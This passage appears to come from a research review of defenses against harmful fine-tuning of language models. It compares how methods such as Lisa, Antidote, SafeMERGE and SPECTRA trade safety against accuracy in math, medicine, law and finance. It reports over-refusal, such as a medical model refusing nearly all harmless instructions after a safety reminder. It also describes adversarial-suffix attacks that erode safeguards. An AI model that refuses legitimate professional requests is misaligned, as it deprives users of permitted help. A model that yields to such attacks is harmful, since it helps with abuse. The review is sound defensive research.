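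Lowering the learning rate is a defense that needs no added method, but few papers compare their own methods with it. With Lisa, a model trained at a learning rate of 0.00001 has a harmful score of 64.4 and an accuracy of 13.6%. An undefended model trained at 0.000001 has a harmful score of 70.3 and an accuracy of 14.0%. Most of the accuracy that Lisa appears to lose is therefore lost by any model that trains less, while Lisa itself lowers the harmful score by about six points.

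The number of passes has an even larger effect. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the Lisa model had learned no measurable math after five passes (4.5% accuracy) and had a harmful score of 54.8. After ten passes, its accuracy was 21.7% and its harmful score was 71.5. None of the tested stopping points produced a model that was both useful and well protected. The undefended model reached 21.0% accuracy in one pass, so Lisa would clearly fail the speed condition in Rosati and colleagues' definition of trainability.

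The results were similar on SST2, the film review task. The Lisa model scored 49.5% with 2,000 examples, no better than guessing, and 91.2% with 3,000, while its harmful score rose from 54.0 to 64.3. In this setup, the problem appeared even on the easiest task. The Booster paper's Lisa model scored 92.3% with only 1,000 examples, so the defense's implementation or strength must differ between the two setups.

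The learning rate can't fully explain why the older defenses failed in the Antidote experiments, because Vaccine gave almost no protection there even at a learning rate of 0.00001. The large LoRA rank, the amount of harmful data and the weak initial alignment probably contributed. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) also found that, against attackers who hold the weights, the protection of six defenses mostly faded as training continued.

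Antidote avoids the sensitivity by waiting until training is over. It scores each weight by its size times the strength of the signal that reaches it when the model processes harmful text:

score = |w| × ‖X‖

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The result depends little on how the customer trained. The model's harmful score on GSM8K changes by only 3.5 points between learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.001, but it is always above 65, so most answers to harmful questions are still unsafe.

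Antidote's effect on accuracy also differs between film reviews and math. Huang and colleagues set it to remove 20% of the weights by default, but only 5% on the math benchmark GSM8K. At the default setting, accuracy on the film-review benchmark SST2 fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%, even at the lower setting. A provider that tuned Antidote on film reviews and kept the same setting for math would presumably have lost more math accuracy than the paper reports.

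A smaller change in the learning rate can matter too. Wang and colleagues followed the Booster paper's recipe closely but doubled the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Booster's harmful score was 42.3, up from 9.5 in its own paper, and the baseline's was 45.8, up from 23.2. Vaccine was now the safest of the four older methods. The comparison isn't controlled, and Wang and colleagues also built the defenses with 1,000 harmful examples, while the Booster paper used 5,000. That difference probably isn't the main cause, since Booster worked with as few as 50 in its own paper.

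On Llama2-7B, the defenses' effects on accuracy differed much less between the two papers than their protection did. Vaccine lost 2.5 points on GSM8K in one paper and 2.7 in the other, while Booster gained 2.0 and 1.4. This stability didn't extend to Vaccine on newer models. Its GSM8K loss on Gemma2-9B was 7.0 points in the Booster paper and 14.8 in the Panacea paper, and on Qwen2-7B it was 3.2 and 11.7. Either the learning rate or a different strength setting for Vaccine could explain these changes, and nobody has varied one while holding the other fixed on these models.

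## What tests on medical, legal, financial and security data show

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from film reviews, news topics, grade-school math and general chat. To test directly whether it applies to professional work, researchers would have to train the same defended model once on a small task and once on contracts or clinical notes, with the same learning rate, number of examples and share of harmful data. A short search found no study that does this for Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa or Booster. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* cites a set of legal questions as well as Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, so it would be a sensible place to look next.

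The closest substitutes for a direct test are experiments that run other defenses on both math and medical questions. Several studies of medical, legal, financial and security models include no small task, so they can't test whether small-task results predict results in professional use. They can still show what a small task leaves out.

### Math and medicine under the same defenses

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models separately on two harmless datasets, GSM8K and PubMedQA, the second of which has the model answer questions about biomedical research with yes, no or maybe. They compared five defenses and left out any that need a custom alignment stage or training algorithm, such as Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and Booster.

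SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and the other four defenses change the weights after training. RESTA subtracts the parameters of an unsafe model, and RESTA-Instruct merges the whole fine-tuned model with an ordinary chat model. SafeMERGE uses the same kind of similarity test as SafeLoRA. When a layer's update ΔW_f fails, SafeMERGE replaces it with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s, where ΔW_s comes from a copy of the model trained on safety data.

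The accuracy rankings on GSM8K and PubMedQA are almost identical. With the undefended model included, the rank correlation is 1.0 on two of the models and 0.94 on the other two, where two adjacent entries swap places. RESTA is last and RESTA-Instruct second to last on both tasks for all four models. The other three defenses often score within a point of each other, which is less than the standard error of a GSM8K score, so their order means little. Still, a provider that rejected RESTA because of its GSM8K scores would also have avoided the defense with the lowest PubMedQA accuracy.

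The size of the loss is harder to predict. The table shows how many points training added on each task and how many of those RESTA removed.

| Model | GSM8K: gain from training | GSM8K: RESTA's loss | PubMedQA: gain from training | PubMedQA: RESTA's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.7 | 2.4 (52%) | 17.4 | 15.5 (89%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 4.0 (91%) | 4.4 | 3.1 (70%) |
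| Qwen-2-7B | 11.8 | 9.4 (80%) | 6.0 | 3.8 (63%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22.4 | 20.7 (92%) | 5.6 | 4.6 (82%) |

The number of points lost on math is a poor guide to the number lost on professional tasks. On Llama-2, RESTA lowered the score by six times as many points on medicine as on math, but on Qwen-2.5 by less than a quarter as many. The share of the training gain that RESTA removed varied much less. It was at least half in all eight cases, and usually far more, so the number of points lost depended mostly on how much the model had learned.

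A provider could estimate how much a defense will reduce performance on a professional task by measuring the share of the training gain it removes on a small task, then multiplying that share by the gain expected on the professional task. For RESTA on Llama-2, using GSM8K as the small task would have predicted a loss of 9 points on PubMedQA, but the actual loss was 15.5. The prediction is wrong partly because training added so little on GSM8K that the share is very uncertain. SST2 would have a different problem, since most of the gain there probably comes from learning to print a label.

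SafeLoRA's effects were small and similar on both tasks. Scores fell 1.2 points on each with Llama-2 and rose 4.2 and 3.2 points with Qwen-2. The best threshold for SafeMERGE's similarity test stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8 across models and tasks, so tuning it on math would probably have worked for PubMedQA. But TIES, another way of blending the weights, worked well for Llama-2 on GSM8K and failed on PubMedQA.

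Defenses that made a model safer after math training didn't always help as much after medical training. When Llama-2 was trained on math, SafeInstruct cut the share of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, from 27.8% to 7.5%. When the model was trained on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, SafeInstruct cut that share only from 12.5% to 12.2%.

RESTA's damage barely showed on general benchmarks. With RESTA, the model scored at most 1.2 points below the undefended model on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, even where it lost 20.7 points on the task it had been trained for.

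Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found an even closer match between math and medicine. Their method freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its embeddings. Before training, it identifies a few directions in the embeddings that the original model's refusals depend on. It then minimizes

L_task + λ‖Pδ‖²

where δ is an edit and P keeps only the part of it that lies in the refusal directions. The model can change freely in every other direction, so the penalty should matter most for tasks that need those same directions.

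The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA after training on harmless data. OpenOrca is a collection of general instructions. The attack success rates are averages over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard | Loss | Attack success, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 81.0 → 79.3 | 1.7 | 36.3 → 4.2 |
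| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 79.2 → 77.5 | 1.7 | 35.3 → 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenOrca | 82.7 → 80.4 | 2.3 | 37.0 → 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 78.0 → 74.3 | 3.7 | 42.3 → 6.0 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, RefusalGuard lowered task scores by 1.7 points in both math and medicine, and lowered attack success by about 31 or 32 points in each. The loss on GSM8K, the math benchmark, was more than twice as large on Gemma-2-2B, so changing the base model made more difference than changing the subject. A provider that measured the math loss on Gemma would have overestimated the medical loss on Llama.

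The exact agreement is partly luck, since both standard test sets have about 1,300 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 points. The GSM8K figures are also odd because the Llama model trained with LoRA scored higher on exact match (83.5%) than on accuracy (81.0%), although exact match is supposed to be the stricter measure.

Some of the loss may come from differences between RefusalGuard and LoRA other than the safety penalty, because they are different ways of fine-tuning. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also varied λ while keeping the method fixed. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered attack success from 41% to 12% and a general usefulness score from 78.1 to 77.2. Raising it further to 0.5 lowered attack success by only 5 more percentage points and usefulness by another 2.3 points. They report one curve rather than one per task, so we can't tell whether the trade-off starts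 to worsen at the same λ for math and medicine.

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. PubMedQA has three possible answers, one more than SST2. Both cover medicine but are still small standard tasks, so these results are better evidence about a change of subject than about professional work.

### Safety after training in different fields

Ordinary professional data can weaken a model's safety, and how much seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the field. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports 216 runs covering three small models, three fields, four training methods and three random seeds. Misleading statements were added to otherwise clean data in half of the runs, but this made no consistent difference.

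The health data combines MedQA and PubMedQA. The legal data combines multiple-choice questions about court holdings with questions about contract clauses. The financial data combines general financial questions with sentences labeled for sentiment. The next table shows the effect of ordinary training on the clean data. Attack success is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, and TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is scored by multiple choice.

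| Model | Attack success before training | After health data | After legal data | After financial data | TruthfulQA change: health / legal / finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | −6.9 / −0.8 / −5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 | −2.6 / +2.2 / +2.1 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | −0.7 / −0.4 / −2.0 |

Health data raised attack success most in both models that had safety training to lose. Legal data did the least harm.

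*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for legal data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on several datasets and then attacked it with three methods that search for adversarial prompts. The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7% after training with either 500 legal examples or 476 cybersecurity examples. It rose to 20.4% after training with general instructions and to 20.0% with electrical engineering questions.

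These differences are too small to rank the fields. The scores are consistent with a test of 80 prompts, so legal and cybersecurity training each added seven successful attacks out of 240, and general instructions added four. Cybersecurity training didn't clearly make the model more likely to help with cybercrime. Under one attack, the success rate on cybercrime prompts rose from 37.5% to 43.8%, which is one more prompt out of 16.

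The model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks of general ability all stayed within 0.7 points of the originals after legal and cybersecurity training. The experiment included no defenses, so it shows only that a provider can't use these benchmarks to detect a change in safety.

Medical training doesn't change safety in a consistent direction. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with the general models their developers started from. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions. Seven of the 14 medical models violated medical ethics less often than their starting models, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance.

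Models in the same family often changed in the same direction on safety. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. MedGemma was an exception, with more violations than its starting model at 4 billion parameters and fewer at 27 billion. The developers used different data and training methods, so nobody can attribute these changes to medical content alone. But given this variation, a provider can learn little about one medical model's safety from another's results.

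### Safety methods on health, legal and financial data

Paramkusham also tested three methods meant to preserve safety, and none reduced attack success in the two models with safety training. The methods are simpler than the 2024 defenses, but one, safety replay, resembles Lisa's alternation without the distance penalty. It mixes up to 5,000 answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, into the customer's training data.

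Safety replay raised attack success by 9.6 points on average. The increase was 44.7 points for Gemma-2 2B on clean health data and 24.5 points on clean financial data. The result also depended heavily on the random seed. Three otherwise identical runs of Gemma on financial data had attack success rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

The safety data is the most likely cause. HH-RLHF contains answers that people preferred, and most of them are helpful replies rather than refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on those answers alone, with no professional data, attack success rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Replay also involved more training than the baseline. On health data it used smaller batches and added 4,072 replay examples, so it made about 2,500 updates instead of 900 at the same learning rate. The experiment is therefore evidence against this replay recipe, but much weaker evidence against Lisa,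 which replays safe answers to harmful questions.

Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had no effect because it barely trained the model. Its loss is −log σ(m), where m measures how much training has raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The loss stayed at log 2, or 0.693, throughout training, which is its value when m = 0. The third method added half of a separately trained safety update to the finished weights. It raised attack success by 1.3 points on average and lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 3.8 points.

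Professional data can also distort safety scores. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". In an earlier version of the paper, Llama 3.2 1B seemed to lose most of its safety after training on legal data, with an attack success rate of 70.2%. But the model had started writing "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the scoring program didn't recognize. Correcting this error lowered the rate to 10.2%.

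Even with reliable safety scores, the 216 runs could not test whether results on small tasks predict results in professional use. They include no tasks on film reviews, news topics or math, and they measure success in each field by loss on held-out text rather than by correct answers. The runs do show that a method's effect in one professional field may not predict its effect in another.

### Harms specific to the field

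Defense papers usually measure safety with general prompts about topics such as weapons, fraud and hacking. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes experiments on Vaccine, Booster and similar methods for relying mainly on harmful data from the same source used to build the defenses, such as BeaverTails. Hospitals also face other risks, such as a model helping someone alter a patient's record.

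Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of harm in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They took five public models that others had trained for medicine, law or finance and repaired them with SPECTRA, a method that needs no further training.

SPECTRA starts from the refusal direction r, the difference between a model's average embedding for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones. It takes r from the original chat model and changes a weight matrix W in the professional model to

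W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that lies in directions common in responses to harmful prompts. Where the layer used to produce h, it now produces h + α(rᵀΠh)r. An output with a large component in those directions is shifted strongly toward refusal, and other outputs should barely change.

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after the repair. The general prompts are 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. In the third column, an attacker adds an adversarial suffix to general requests. The field prompts are harmful requests specific to medicine, law or finance.

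| Model | General prompts, plain | General prompts, with adversarial suffix | Field prompts, plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.0 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Before the repair, the medical Llama-2 model refused every plain, general harmful request but complied with more than a quarter of the harmful medical ones. A provider that tested only with the general prompts would have concluded that the model needed no repair. In all five models, prompts from the model's own field revealed more harm than general prompts did.

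SPECTRA improved general safety in most tests. It was much more effective on Gemma-2 than on Llama-2, where the finance model still complied with 47% of requests with an adversarial suffix. The success rate of TAP, another automated attack, rose slightly on the Gemma finance model after the repair, from 8% to 10%.

Every model became safer on prompts from its own field, even though SPECTRA used no harmful prompts written for that field. The Llama-2 finance model improved by only two prompts out of 142. No standard safety tests existed for law or finance, so Chhabra and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate prompts and then filtered them by hand. The scores in those two fields therefore depend on one language model's output and a few researchers' judgment of what is harmful.

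Accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions changed little. Both medical models' scores stayed the same on PubMedQA and MedMCQA. On two legal tasks, the Llama-2 law model rose from 28.4% to 29.4% at classifying trademarks and fell from 65.2% to 63.0% at recognizing hearsay. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, the Llama-2 finance model rose from 66.7% to 70.0% and the Gemma-2 one fell from 68.0% to 66.7%. The finance scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case the Llama-2 rise would be five more correct answers.

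The legal tests have the opposite problem from SST2. The trademark task has five categories, so random guessing would score about 20%. The law model scored not much higher before the repair, so it had little skill to lose. SPECTRA changes models after training, so none of these tests can show whether a defense would have stopped the models from learning their fields.

### Legitimate requests that look harmful

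A film-review task may miss refusals that matter in medicine and security. Very few film reviews resemble requests for dangerous help, but ordinary questions in these fields often do. For example, a pharmacist may ask how much of a drug is lethal, and a security analyst may ask how malware spreads. One prompt in Pandey and colleagues' cybersecurity data describes Maikspy, a spyware program for Android phones, and shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help writing spyware. The expected answer recommends protective software.

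Nakao and Takemoto tested this kind of confusion directly by rewriting each of their 270 harmful instructions as a similar harmless one that a robot could carry out. The harmful instructions cover nine kinds of misconduct, including ignoring emergencies, giving patients the wrong drugs and tampering with medical devices. Some of them sound reasonable, such as one that asks the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine, which is harmful because the robot has no authority to do so. Models refused such plausible instructions less often than openly destructive ones.

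On average, the 72 models in the full study refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Safer models didn't refuse more of them overall, so high safety doesn't require this loss of usefulness. But within the Claude and Gemini families, which had seven models each, the safer versions tended to refuse more of them.

A small change meant to improve safety can make a medical model refuse almost all harmless instructions. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of 17 of the least safe models. The models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but the share of harmless instructions that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma refused rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. The reminder changes the prompt and is not a fine-tuning defense, but a defense with the same effect could leave accuracy on film reviews unchanged.

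Chhabra and colleagues found a similar hidden drawback in SafeMERGE. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, SafeMERGE lowered scores on GSM8K and PubMedQA by at most 0.4 points. When Chhabra and colleagues applied it to their five professional models, it raised the share of ordinary instructions that the models wrongly refused by 11 to 19 percentage points. SPECTRA changed that share by at most 1.3 points. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and uses different models, so it may understate how well a carefully tuned SafeMERGE can perform. It still suggests that tests of accuracy on questions with fixed answers can miss a large rise in refusals.

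Even this test was easy for SPECTRA, because the 1,000 instructions came from Alpaca, a general collection. SPECTRA should not affect how a model answers such instructions, since they have little in common with harmful prompts. A toxicologist's questions might have much more in common with harmful prompts. The protected region is also broad, with Π covering 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions in the medical Llama-2 model. Nobody has yet reported how often the repaired medical model refuses legitimate questions about poisons or overdoses.

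Antibody and Bayesian Data Scheduler could have a related problem during training, because a security company's most useful examples may look suspicious and so be given little weight.

### Long answers

Most of the professional tests above also have short answers. MedQA and MedMCQA answers are one option from a list, PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, and answers to the two legal tasks are labels. The legal training answers in Pandey and colleagues' data are short too, averaging 46 tokens, compared with 123 and 374 for the answers in their two harmful datasets.

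Small losses can add up over a long document. Suppose a defense raises the chance of a serious mistake in any one sentence from 1% to 2%, and mistakes are independent. The share of one-sentence answers without a serious mistake falls from 99% to 98%, but the share of 40-sentence reports without one falls from about 67% (0.99⁴⁰) to about 45% (0.98⁴⁰). A one-point loss on a short task could therefore correspond to a 22-point loss on reports, even if the defense damages every sentence equally.

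This is only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent and a reader may catch some of them. Few of the experiments measure anything similar. Paramkusham's legal data includes long contracts, but training cut every example off at 512 tokens, and nobody graded the text the models wrote.

Chhabra and colleagues came closest to testing longer work in the SPECTRA paper, which used MultiChallenge, a benchmark of conversations with several turns. One part of it checks whether a model keeps following an earlier instruction. The Gemma-2 finance model's score on that part fell from 29.4% to 13.0% after the repair, although its accuracy on finance questions dropped by only 1.3 points. The Gemma-2 medical model's score rose from 10.1% to 23.5%, and scores across all five models did not move in a consistent direction. That part has only about 70 conversations, so the finance model's drop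 could be chance, and a provider would need a much larger test to find out.
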